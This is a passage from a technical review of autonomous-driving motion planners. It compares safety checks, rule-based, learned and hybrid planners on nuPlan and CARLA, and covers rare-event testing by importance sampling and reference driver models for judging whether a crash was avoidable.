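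The methods differ much more when lane changes are forced. On two lanes, adding the lane rules to the Q-order check cut its collision rate from 62.0% to 12.5%, and the full system's rate was 7.1%. When Yan and colleagues removed the lane rules and the related changes from the full system, its rate rose to 62.3%. When they removed the state-machine reward instead, it rose to 12.9%, about the same as the Q-order check with lane rules, which uses a single network. So the 11 networks do not seem to reduce crashes much by themselves. Recognising early that a neighbouring car is moving over matters more, and the rest of the improvement depends on the reward.

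The size of the improvement over the unchecked planner is less informative because that planner performed very poorly, crashing in 91.4% of 40-second drives on an ordinary two-lane road. Tomashevskiy's unchecked motorway planner crashed in 8.55% of episodes, though in a different simulator.

With forced lane changes, the full system had no collisions in training but crashed in 4.6 to 7.3% of test episodes. This is also hard to explain, because training includes random actions and should be at least as dangerous as testing. Perhaps the training traffic was milder, or the two rates are not directly comparable.

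The speeds are also far below those on a real motorway. The surrounding cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the ego vehicle could not exceed 10 m/s. In a separate three-lane test, it averaged 7.34 m/s without a collision. Forced lane changes lowered the average to 6.69 m/s and raised the collision rate to 13.4%. The ego vehicle could detect vehicles up to 50 metres away. At its maximum braking of 6 m/s², it needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s but 75 metres from 30 m/s, so at motorway speed it would detect a stationary vehicle too late to stop.

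The planner also reads the true positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from CARLA, so these results test the decision rules without any perception error. Because Yan and colleagues do not report how often the safe-distance table rejected the first network's choice, it is unclear how much of the safety came from the policy and how much from the check.

### How rule-based drivers compare

Li and colleagues also tested a lattice planner, which generates candidate trajectories and picks the best one without learning. It had about 20 collisions in 1,200 episodes, compared with about five for their complete learned planner. The lattice planner merged 1.0 to 1.4 seconds sooner, so it may have accepted tighter gaps.

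A rule-based driver's collision rate depends heavily on the road. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an IDM driver that stayed in its lane. At two consecutive junctions with traffic lights, it collided in 3% of episodes in dense traffic, compared with 26% for an ordinary learned policy. On a longer route with a roundabout, a slip road and a stretch of motorway, the rates were 32% and 24%. The IDM has no rule for finding a gap in another lane, which this route requires. The paper's own planner, which uses a learned model to predict risk, collided in 3% of episodes at the junctions and 5% on the longer route. All the learned planners chose acceleration from a continuous range, so the figures are only a rough guide to discrete-action planning.

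The same weakness probably explains why the IDM takeover did so badly at merging in CARLA, with collisions in 51.8% of episodes. When the learned policy proposes an unsafe action, control passes to a formula that uses only the vehicle ahead. If the car is already moving into the next lane, the danger may be beside or behind it, and switching to a simple fallback is safer only if the fallback can handle that situation.

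### Why checked cars still crash

These collision rates combine all kinds of impact, so readers have to infer the causes from the design of each check and test. Four kinds of failure are likely, and they need different remedies.

A car that brakes hard for the car ahead can still be hit from behind, because a human driver following it needs time to react. IDM cars have no reaction delay, so simulations that use them probably produce too few of these crashes.

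Avoiding rear impacts can also cause frontal ones under the safe-distance table that Yan and colleagues use. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a car cuts in 5 metres ahead at 5.5 m/s. If the car behind is too close and changing lanes is unsafe, the table makes the ego vehicle keep its speed, and at these speeds it would hit the car ahead in 1.1 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² after one decision step would close the gap by only 2.25 metres, so the ego vehicle could avoid the car ahead, and the driver behind might also brake in time.

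A gap that is long enough when a lane change starts can become too short before the lane change ends. If the manoeuvre takes four seconds and a car behind is 5 m/s faster, the gap shrinks by 20 metres. Li and colleagues assume in their check that neighbouring cars hold their speed, so the check does not account for a driver who accelerates to close the gap.

Checks also have to allow for the time a vehicle spends in two lanes. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes a filter for lorries that does this. It allows a lane change only if the lorry will have enough room behind the leader in the old lane until it has left that lane, and enough room ahead and behind in the new one. The calculation includes the length of each vehicle, which matters more for a lorry than for a car.

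At 25 m/s, a car whose planner decides every half second may travel almost 12.5 metres before it responds. Yan and colleagues' planner decides every 0.125 seconds and drives at no more than 10 m/s, so it travels at most 1.25 metres between decisions. Their tests therefore provide little evidence about the delays caused by long decision intervals.

The action list can also be too limited. The strongest braking action in the platoon study is only 2 m/s², at which a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 193 metres to stop. A check that can choose only from this list cannot make an emergency stop.

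A shield can account for a known delay in its data by acting sooner. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields for following a car when data on its position and speed arrive late, with delays in steps of half a second. Longer delays made the shields intervene earlier and for longer, because they had to account for the worst the other car could have done in the meantime. The shields prevented collisions in all the situations tested.

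The forced lane changes in CARLA are the clearest example of neighbours breaking the assumed limits. The full system had no collisions in the ordinary two-lane test but collided in 7.1% of episodes when neighbours could move over regardless of the gap. Some episodes probably contained no forced lane change, so the risk per forced lane change would be higher than 7.1%. When a car moves over from directly alongside, braking may not create room in time.

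A check based on likely behaviour is especially vulnerable to this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) predicts what other drivers will do and masks actions that would be unsafe if they did it, but acknowledges that this ignores many dangerous cases that could arise if other drivers were adversarial. *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) predicts the neighbouring vehicles' behaviour with the IDM and MOBIL. A check that uses these models will look unusually accurate in any simulator that moves its traffic with the same formulas.

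The proof for Tomashevskiy's check guarantees that each action stays within the risk limit, provided that a suitable fallback exists. But the risk depends on distance to other vehicles, so staying within the limit does not prove that the car can stop in time. The proof also does not help if every available action exceeds the limit.

### Does removing the check bring the crashes back?

Envelopes probably do make discrete-action planners safer, at least in part. The direct test of whether training under a check teaches safer habits is to train a policy with the check, switch it off and run the same traffic again. In Tomashevskiy's comparison, which comes close to this test, the policy without a check crashed about 12 times as often on average, but it had never trained with one. Yan and colleagues' version without the extra networks crashed in 61.2% of episodes with forced lane changes, but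 it also appears to have learned without them from the start, so neither result answers the question.

When Li and colleagues' check replaces an action during training, the software credits the outcome only to the replacement. The policy's estimate for the blocked action may therefore stay too high. Without the check, the policy could choose that action, which is a reason to expect more crashes.

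Baheri and colleagues replace the blocked action and also record it with a large penalty. This should make the policy less dependent on the check, though the policy cannot learn from these penalties about dangers that the gap rule misses. In the earlier experiments outside driving, some policies became dependent on a shield and others kept part of its benefit.

Other researchers try to make the policy safe enough to drive without a separate check. In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) train one network to estimate reward and another to estimate risk, then combine the two estimates when choosing an action. The planner still uses the risk estimate after training, but a high enough reward estimate can outweigh it.

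*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) applies safety constraints only during training, for several connected cars merging together in highway-env. In dense traffic, its crash rate was 56% lower than that of the best alternative tested. The remaining crash rate, 44% of the alternative's, is too high to justify leaving out a safety check during driving on a car with no safety driver.

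## In simulated city traffic, which does better: rules, a learned policy or both?

In 2023, a planner that used only hand-written rules beat the best learned planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary scenes, but planners that combine learning with rules now score highest.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes covering 14 kinds of situation. PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 in log replay and 92 in IDM traffic, while the best learned planner scored 73 and 72. Even the plain IDM, a formula more than 20 years old, scored 76 and 77.

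### How PDM-Closed works

PDM-Closed first searches the map for a sequence of lanes to follow. It predicts where other road users will go by assuming they hold their speed and direction. It then uses the IDM to generate 15 candidate plans, which combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane. The speeds are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit. The positions are the centre line and one metre to either side of it.

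The planner simulates four seconds of each candidate, including the errors that the car's controller would make in following it. It then scores the results with a rule that closely resembles nuPlan's own. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, write this rule as

score = *C* · *A* · *M* · (weighted average of the driving measures),

where *C* depends on collisions, *A* on staying on the road and *M* on making some progress. The driving measures are time to collision, direction, speed, progress and comfort. If *C*, *A* or *M* is zero, the whole score is zero, so a smooth plan that ends in a serious crash loses to a jerky one that doesn't. The car drives the plan with the highest score, but brakes hard instead if it expects that plan to cause a collision within two seconds.

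PDM-Closed therefore uses rules to generate plans and score them, and rules can also reject the highest-scoring one. Much of its lead over the plain IDM comes from having several plans to choose from. In IDM traffic, its score drops from 92 to 89 without the side positions, to 88 without the choice of target speeds and to 86 without the predictions.

PDM-Closed also had two advantages that have little to do with good driving. It chose plans using a near copy of the benchmark's marking scheme, and the IDM controlled both PDM-Closed's candidate plans and the surrounding traffic. The IDM traffic cannot explain the whole result, because PDM-Closed also led by 20 points in log replay. The marking scheme probably explains only a little. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested a textbook planner that samples smooth curves around the route and ranks them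 by its own costs. That planner scored 90.0 on Val14 in log replay, less than three points below PDM-Closed.

Adding a learned part did not improve the driving at first. Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams with a hybrid version, but its network adjusted only the part of the plan beyond the first two seconds. nuPlan's controller does not use that part, so the network raised the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. When the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the score in IDM traffic fell from 92 to 58.

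### What learned planners have gained since

Most learned planners imitate recorded human drivers. Diffusion Planner, one of the best known, comes within three points of PDM-Closed on Val14 in log replay but is more than nine points behind in IDM traffic. Newer imitation planners have a similar weakness. *CarPLAN* (2026) reports 91.4 in log replay and 84.6 in IDM traffic. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 82.6 in IDM traffic, compared with 79.9 for its baseline, a strong learned planner.

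*ExecDiffuser* (2026) describes a diffusion planner that averages 85.6 over six nuPlan settings, slightly more than PDM-Closed's 84.5. PDM-Closed's average is lowered mainly by its score of 65 on difficult scenes in log replay. In IDM traffic on Val14, the diffusion planner scores about five points less than PDM-Closed.

Reinforcement learning has closed more of the gap in IDM traffic. The planner in *CaRL* scores 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic after training on 500 million simulated steps. At each step its reward is

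*r* = *R* · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … − *T*,

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 that drops below 1 for a lesser fault, such as speeding. *T* is 1 for a collision or for running a red light, and these also end the drive. A car that crashes halfway therefore loses the 50 points it could still have earned, plus one. A crash near the end of the route costs very little. On nuPlan, where the simulation keeps running after the car has finished its route, the team added a constant reward for every further moment of driving.

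Earlier rewards added up separate marks for speed, position and heading, which made loopholes likely. With one such reward, some cars learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing still at a red light earned full marks for speed. The simpler reward gives the car less guidance at each step. It did worse than the older reward with small training batches but better with larger ones.

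Two things may inflate this planner's score. It was trained among IDM cars, and in the dense-traffic test described earlier its score fell by more than half when learned traffic replaced them. It also outputs steering and acceleration commands directly, while most rivals output a trajectory that nuPlan's controller follows imperfectly. Ghosh and colleagues found that a better controller raised the Val14 score of their own learned planner from 78.4 to 82.5, so some of the differences between planners' scores come from control rather than planning.

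A rule-based planner still beat the reinforcement learner on a harder test in CARLA, scoring 73 to 64. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule-based planner received advance information from the simulator about which kind of dangerous situation was coming and had special rules for some of them. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with 16.4.

GigaFlow, the self-play system, has the best score of any purely learned planner here. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, list it at 93.8 on Val14 in IDM traffic, 1.7 points above PDM-Closed, although it had never trained on nuPlan data. Self-play systems like GigaFlow simulate hundreds or thousands of scenes at once to collect experience faster (*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

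GigaFlow's developers have not released the model, which makes the result hard to check. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on the same ideas using a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its policies usually chose the correct lane for a turn and crossed junctions without collisions, but they performed worse than GigaFlow on two other benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained through self-play may fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. IDM traffic is a poor test of that coordination, because IDM cars don't drive much like people either.

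### The scores side by side

Val14 mostly contains ordinary driving. Test14-hard is a smaller set of nuPlan scenes, chosen because PDM-Closed did badly on them. interPlan adds obstacles, traffic or new destinations to nuPlan scenes. For example, the car may have to pass a crashed vehicle or change lanes in a dense queue.

The table gives the latest scores out of 100, mainly from Look, Ghosh et al., Le Large et al. and *CaRL*. Ghosh et al. developed RAD, a rule-based planner, and LAD, a language-based one. FlowDrive and Mosaic come from Le Large's group.

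| Planner | Type | Val14, log replay | Val14, IDM traffic | Test14-hard, IDM traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 62.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| Look's curve sampler | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| RAD | Rules | – | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 | 25 |
| CarPLAN | Learned | 91.4 | 84.6 | – | – |
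| GRID-Planner | Learned | – | 82.6 | 71.2 | – |
| ExecDiffuser | Learned | – | 87.1 | 74.6 | 38 |
| LAD | Learned | – | 78.4 | 70.8 | 40 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| GigaFlow | Learned | – | 93.8 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | Both | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
| FlowDrive with rules | Both | 94.8 | 93.0 | – | 44 |
| RAD and LAD combined | Both | – | 92.4 | 81.4 | 74 |
| Mosaic | Both | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | 54 |

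A one-point gain on Val14 is equivalent to about 11 scenes going from zero to full marks. GigaFlow's lead over PDM-Closed in IDM traffic is therefore equivalent to about 19 such scenes, and Mosaic's lead over GigaFlow to four or five.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reran PDM-Closed on Val14 and reproduced its published scores to within 0.01 points. It also found that reinforcement training had raised another planner's score but made its sharpest jolts worse, so a higher score doesn't mean better driving in every respect.

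interPlan scores are much less consistent. Most sources give Diffusion Planner about 25, but *GRID-Planner* gives it 52.9 and its own planner 57.3. These two figures probably come from a different set-up, so the table leaves them out. The version of interPlan that Le Large and colleagues used has only 80 scenes, and a single scene can change the average by 1.25 points.

### When rules generate the plans

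PDM-Closed chooses its lanes once, at the start of a scene, and never changes lane. If a stopped lorry blocks the way, all 15 of its candidate trajectories may be blocked. RAD keeps the basic design but searches for a path again at every step. It also considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic, and adds a library of typical manoeuvres from recorded human driving. When the car is blocked, RAD reduces the penalties for leaving the road or driving on the wrong side.

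These changes raised the interPlan score from 42 to 72 and the Test14-hard score from 75.2 to 80.5, while the Val14 score hardly changed. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes labelled hard require only a lane change or a new route. Look's results support this, because the curve sampler scores lower than PDM-Closed on Val14 but four points higher on Test14-hard. PDM-Closed's low score on Test14-hard is therefore poor evidence that rules in general can't handle difficult traffic.

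RAD's extra freedom would be riskier on a real road, where a car pulling into the oncoming lane to pass a lorry may be unable to see what is coming.

LAD tests whether a language model can contribute what the rules lack. It feeds an encoded description of the scene into a small language model, which can write a short phrase about what the car is doing. The model then picks one trajectory from a very long fixed list, which makes LAD a discrete-action planner. Planning takes 43 milliseconds without the phrase and 102 with it.

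LAD gained more from extra input than from language. Adding barriers, cones and other stationary objects to the network's input raised its Test14-hard score from 59.7 to 68.5. Adding the language model and training it on questions and answers about driving raised the score from 68.9 to 70.8.

The combined planner adds LAD's plan to RAD's candidates and uses rules to choose among them. This improves on RAD alone by 0.8 points on Test14-hard, 2 on interPlan and 0.04 on Val14. If interPlan has 80 scenes here too, 2 points is less than two scenes can contribute to the score. These results are weak evidence that rules and language complement each other, though they may well do so.

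### When rules score the plans

Rules can improve a learned planner much more by choosing among its plans. A typical method makes several shifted copies of the network's trajectory, scores them roughly as PDM-Closed would and follows the best one. With such rules, Diffusion Planner's score in IDM traffic rises from 82.8 to 92.9 on Val14 and from 69.2 to 82.0 on Test14-hard. Some of this gain probably comes from choosing plans by the criteria nuPlan uses for scoring.

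Mosaic applies the idea to two complete planners, PDM-Closed and the rule-assisted version of FlowDrive. At each step both propose a trajectory, and a common set of rules picks one. The two score equally in 52.6% of steps, PDM-Closed scores higher in 28.8% and FlowDrive scores higher in 18.6%. Each planner is better at some kinds of scene, so choosing between them gives a higher average score than using either alone. In interPlan's scenes with crashed cars, each planner scores zero alone and the combination scores 30.

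A scoring rule only ranks the plans it receives, and the highest-scoring one may still be dangerous. Mosaic reduces a plan's score in proportion to how much the ego vehicle would overlap with whatever it hits. Suppose plan A would earn 0.95 for its driving but hits another car, overlapping it by 5% of the ego vehicle's area. Its score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Plan B hits nothing but is slower and earns 0.85, so scoring alone would choose plan A despite the collision.

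### When rules veto the plans

Mosaic therefore checks each plan before scoring it and rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both plans, the car brakes at 8 m/s² in a straight line. Le Large and colleagues ran Val14 in IDM traffic with and without this check:

| Version | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenes | Scenes scored zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
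| Both planners, no veto | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the veto | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive with the veto | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the veto | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

The veto cut collisions by 60%. Combining the two planners led to fewer failed scenes but no further drop in collisions. This suggests that the safety gain comes from the veto, and that choosing between planners improves the driving in other ways.

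The two original planners had 25 collisions each, with a weaker veto that worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². The full system still had 16, ten of which the team considered unavoidable. In five of those, the scene began in or just before a crash, and in the other five the recording contained faulty detections of other road users. Four more collisions came from noise or from predictions that other vehicles would hold their speed and direction. The last two were the other vehicle's fault, but the scoring software had counted them against the ego vehicle.

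This veto is much weaker than the envelopes described earlier. If the ego vehicle follows another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, the prediction shows no collision and the check passes. RSS with the example values would require 20.9 metres, because the car ahead might brake. The emergency stop doesn't have to pass any check, unlike the fallback in online verification. The emergency stop was needed in only 0.12% of steps, though IDM traffic probably understates the danger of being hit from behind.

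SafetyNet offers the cleanest test of adding a rule layer, because Vitelli and colleagues ran the same learned planner with and without it on 80 hours of driving held back from training. Per 1,000 simulated miles, the rule layer cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6, close calls from 74.5 to 45.0 and cases of uncomfortable braking from 312.8 to 24.2, but it raised cases of passiveness from 213.9 to 277.0. It kept collisions low even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving.

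Many rejected plans would have taken the car off the road because the network cut corners. Others would have hit buses or other large vehicles, whose size the network did not properly account for. Simple geometric rules easily catch both kinds of mistake, which helps explain why the improvement was so large.

The other cars in this simulation kept to their recorded paths and could react only by changing speed, such as slowing down to avoid the ego vehicle. None swerved or cut in front of a hesitating car, so the ego vehicle's extra passiveness might cause more trouble among human drivers than it did here.

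Even with the rule layer, the car had one collision every 217 simulated miles. Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers, and the rule layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate, a drive of that length would average fewer than one collision, so the road test was too short to check the simulated result.

### Editing the policy instead

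A veto catches the learned policy's mistakes one at a time, without correcting the policy itself. Guan and Li instead correct the policy, using the correcting network described earlier. They compared this with ordinary retraining, in which reinforcement learning changes the whole original network. Of the 1,708 nuPlan scenes in their test, the original policy collided or left the road in 244 and drove safely in 1,464.

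| Policy | Unsafe scenes made safe | Safe scenes made unsafe | Unsafe scenes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Edited | 117 | 13 | 140 |
| Retrained | 111 | 593 | 726 |

The 48% reduction that Guan and Li report counts only the 117 repairs. Subtracting the 13 new failures lowers it to 43%. Retraining repaired almost as many scenes, 45.5%, but kept only 59.5% of the safe ones safe, so it tripled the total number of failures. Retraining probably did worse than it had to, because it used only scenes in which the original policy had failed. Mixing in ordinary scenes might have preserved more of the policy's skill.

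The edited policy intervened in about 6% of the originally safe scenes and 83% of the unsafe ones. In one case, the ego vehicle was slowing for a red light when a car from the side began moving into its path. Under the original policy, the ego vehicle braked harder and was hit, while under the edited policy it sped up slightly in three short bursts and passed with 53 centimetres to spare. The other car followed a recording, so the test doesn't show how a human driver would have responded to the ego vehicle speeding up.

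Guan and Li's safety theorem assumes exact knowledge of which states the original policy can handle and which are recoverable, but the car relies on estimates. One network estimates how likely the original policy is to stay safe (*F*), and another estimates how well the car could recover (*G*). The correction switches on when *F* is below 0.3 and *G* is at least 0.1, and switches off when *F* rises above 0.9.

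Suppose the original policy is heading for a crash that a correction could prevent. The true value of *F* is 0, which would start the correction, but the first network estimates 0.4, so the correction stays off and the car crashes. The opposite error makes the software interfere with a policy that was driving safely. The training data can't establish the true value of *F* either, because a state is counted as safe if nothing went wrong before the simulation ended, whereas the theorem requires safety forever.

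The theorem guarantees that, with exact knowledge and predictable surroundings, the edited policy will never turn a safe scene into an unsafe one. The 13 new failures confirm that the tested system did not meet these conditions. A separate veto would still be useful after the editing, since 140 of the 1,708 scenes ended in a collision or off the road.

### When the planner has to rely on imperfect perception

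All the nuPlan results assume accurate perception, which may favour rules that depend on exact positions. Look tested this with UniAD, an end-to-end network that detects other road users and predicts their movements before its learned planner chooses a path. He left the perception unchanged and replaced the planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn. The simulator, HUGSIM, generates camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds other cars, some of which steer straight at the car being tested.

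Nine of the 16 scored higher than the learned planner and seven lower. The best raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100 over 436 scenes. It searches for a path that the car can physically drive, then optimises the speed and steering along it. In 80 scenes with a stationary car, it hit that car 13 times, while the learned planner hit it 31 times. So good rules can work with imperfect perception, although the choice of rules matters a lot.

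UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenes using its own perception. The textbook planner's advantage also disappeared when another car steered at the driverless car. UniAD did not predict the turn, so the rules checked the plan against a wrong prediction of the other car's path.

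## How are rare dangerous encounters tested, and when is a crash the planner's fault?

The 1,118 scenes in nuPlan's Val14 set add up to less than five hours of driving. That is enough to compare planners, but far too little to estimate how often one would cause a fatal crash.

If a planner causes deaths at a rate of *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3. So *n* miles without a death show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death, or about 474 million miles if one death occurs.

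Waymo's published safety data covered just over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Even if nobody had died in that distance, the data would only show a death rate below about 1.4 per 100 million miles. Simulation alone doesn't solve the problem, because Baidu's simulator, at its stated maximum of 100,000 kilometres a day, would need 13 years to cover 300 million miles, and for most of that time nothing dangerous would happen.

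### Making rare events common

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator, then corrects the estimated crash rate for the change. Suppose a neighbouring driver cuts in dangerously in one drive out of 10,000, and the planner crashes in 1% of those drives and in no others. The true rate is one crash per million drives. Without importance sampling, estimating it to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes and therefore about 30 million simulated drives.

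If the simulator instead produces the dangerous cut-in in half of all drives, the planner crashes in 0.5% of all drives, so 30 crashes take only 6,000 drives. Each crash is given a weight of 1/5,000 because the cut-in is 5,000 times as common as it should be. The 30 weighted crashes add up to 0.006, and dividing by 6,000 drives again gives a crash rate of one in a million.

In general, the estimated crash rate is

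(1/*n*) · Σ *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of drives and the sum runs over the drives *x*ᵢ that end in a crash. *P* is the probability of that drive in natural traffic and *Q* its probability in the altered traffic. When the simulator alters several decisions in one drive, the ratios for each decision multiply.

The estimate is right on average only if the altered traffic can still produce every kind of crash that natural traffic can. It may also be very noisy. Suppose the planner can crash, very rarely, when nobody cuts in. Drives without a cut-in are half as common in the altered traffic as in natural traffic, so a crash in one has a weight of about 2. One such crash among the 6,000 drives would raise the estimate more than 300-fold. The assumed natural frequencies also have to be right. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 2,000 drives instead of the assumed once in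 10,000, the estimate will be five times too low.

### Traffic trained to cause trouble

Motorway traffic involves too many manoeuvres for engineers to choose the altered probabilities by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set them. Most surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time, and the network sets when one of them may make a hostile manoeuvre and with what probability. Training rewards the network for making the weighted results vary less, because a steadier estimate needs fewer drives.

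Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning discards the moments when no crash is near and links the critical ones together. In a simpler experiment, where the aim was to make the car crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The same algorithm learned nothing useful when it trained on all the time steps.

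The table gives the number of drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the first test, 3.2 of every 1,000 drives in the trained traffic ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million in natural traffic. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent, but the method cuts the number of drives needed by a factor of only 2,100. The saving is smaller because the weights vary from crash to crash, so it takes about 290 weighted crashes to match the precision of 30 ordinary ones.

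In the last test, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove around a track while a computer fed it simulated traffic. This tests the car's steering and brakes without endangering anyone. But the method varies only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and Feng and colleagues leave weather and other conditions to later work.

Some of the same researchers have since added a driving exam, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They argue that rare emergencies are not the only concern, citing a study in which more than 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The exam covers 14 basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. They run each case three times, and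 the car fails a skill if it collides even once.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applied both tests to a newer version of Autoware. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It crashed in 71% of cases when an oncoming car strayed into its lane, and in 79% when a pedestrian crossed away from a crossing. It had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases but was overcautious in about 81% of them. In the simulated town, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

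The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records covering five years. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces the overall frequency of human crashes, but weaker evidence that it reproduces how people would respond to a car that stops unexpectedly at a roundabout, as Autoware did, because human drivers seldom do this.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

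A weighted crash rate doesn't require anyone to decide who was at fault. Unavoidable crashes count only in proportion to how often they would happen on the road, and human drivers have them too. But many hostile tests have no weights and search for any behaviour that makes the planner crash, which they will find if given enough freedom. In one scene from the simpler experiment by Feng and colleagues, three neighbouring vehicles surrounded the ego vehicle and caused a crash. This is close to the boxed-in case, where no following rule can prevent a crash.

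The attacker may also move in ways that a real car could not. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often attackers exceeded set limits on acceleration, jerk and sideways acceleration. Attackers did so in 36% of time steps with STRIVE, which uses a learned model of traffic; 13% with SafeSim, which uses a diffusion model; and 73% with a rule that steers the attacker along a curve to intercept the car. A car on a dry road can corner harder than the sideways limit of 3 m/s², so some of these movements are possible, though unusual. But the interception rule's attackers reached an average peak of 29 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity.

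Realistic movement doesn't make a crash avoidable either, because the hazard may appear too late. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into the path of end-to-end driving models. When the object was half a second ahead, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision in 22% of cases in one data set and 28% in another. With longer warnings, braking could always prevent it. Leaving out the unavoidable cases changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points, but these cases matter much more when the result is a count of the planner's failures.

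Another approach starts from real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. This should make the attacks more realistic, but a realistic crash can still be unavoidable for the ego vehicle.

### The competent driver in UN Regulation 157

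Engineers can check whether a crash was avoidable by replaying the encounter with a reference driver model in place of the planner. UN Regulation 157 forbids automated lane-keeping systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Under the regulation, a collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver would avoid it in simulation.

The choice of driver model determines how demanding this standard is, because a planner could match an unskilled reference driver and still be unsafe. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, explains that a reference driver should notice a risk early enough to avoid a needlessly violent response and use every available manoeuvre to prevent a crash.

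*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) compares four models. The first comes from a rule in the regulation and brakes at 6 m/s², 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a speed-dependent threshold. The second is the regulation's competent human driver. When the time to collision falls below two seconds, it lifts off the accelerator and starts braking after 0.6 seconds, building up to 7.59 m/s². The third is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gradually, and the fourth is RSS.

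For an ego vehicle at speed *v* approaching a slower car at speed *u* that is moving into its lane, the fuzzy model calculates two distances:

*D*₁ = *vτ* + *v*²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B* + *m*

*D*₂ = *vτ* + *v*²/2*c* − *u*²/2*B*.

Xiao and colleagues give the reaction time *τ* as 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking *b* as 4 m/s², the ego vehicle's hardest braking *c* as 6 m/s², the other car's hardest braking *B* as 7 m/s², and the margin *m* as 2 metres. The distances *D*₁ and *D*₂ are close to RSS distances, without the allowance for accelerating during the reaction time. The model subtracts *m* from the actual gap. If the result is above *D*₁, the ego vehicle does not brake, and at *D*₂ it brakes at 4 m/s². Between the two, braking increases evenly as the gap shrinks. A second measure, for collisions that are imminent at the present speeds, raises the braking from 4 towards 6 m/s².

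Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 25 m/s starts to move into its lane 70 metres ahead. *D*₁ is 92.4 metres and *D*₂ is 52.9, so the fuzzy model brakes at about 2.5 m/s². With the earlier example values, RSS requires 87 metres, so it brakes at 4 m/s². The competent driver does nothing yet, because the time to collision is 14 seconds. If neither car changed speed, it would not brake until the gap had shrunk to 10 metres.

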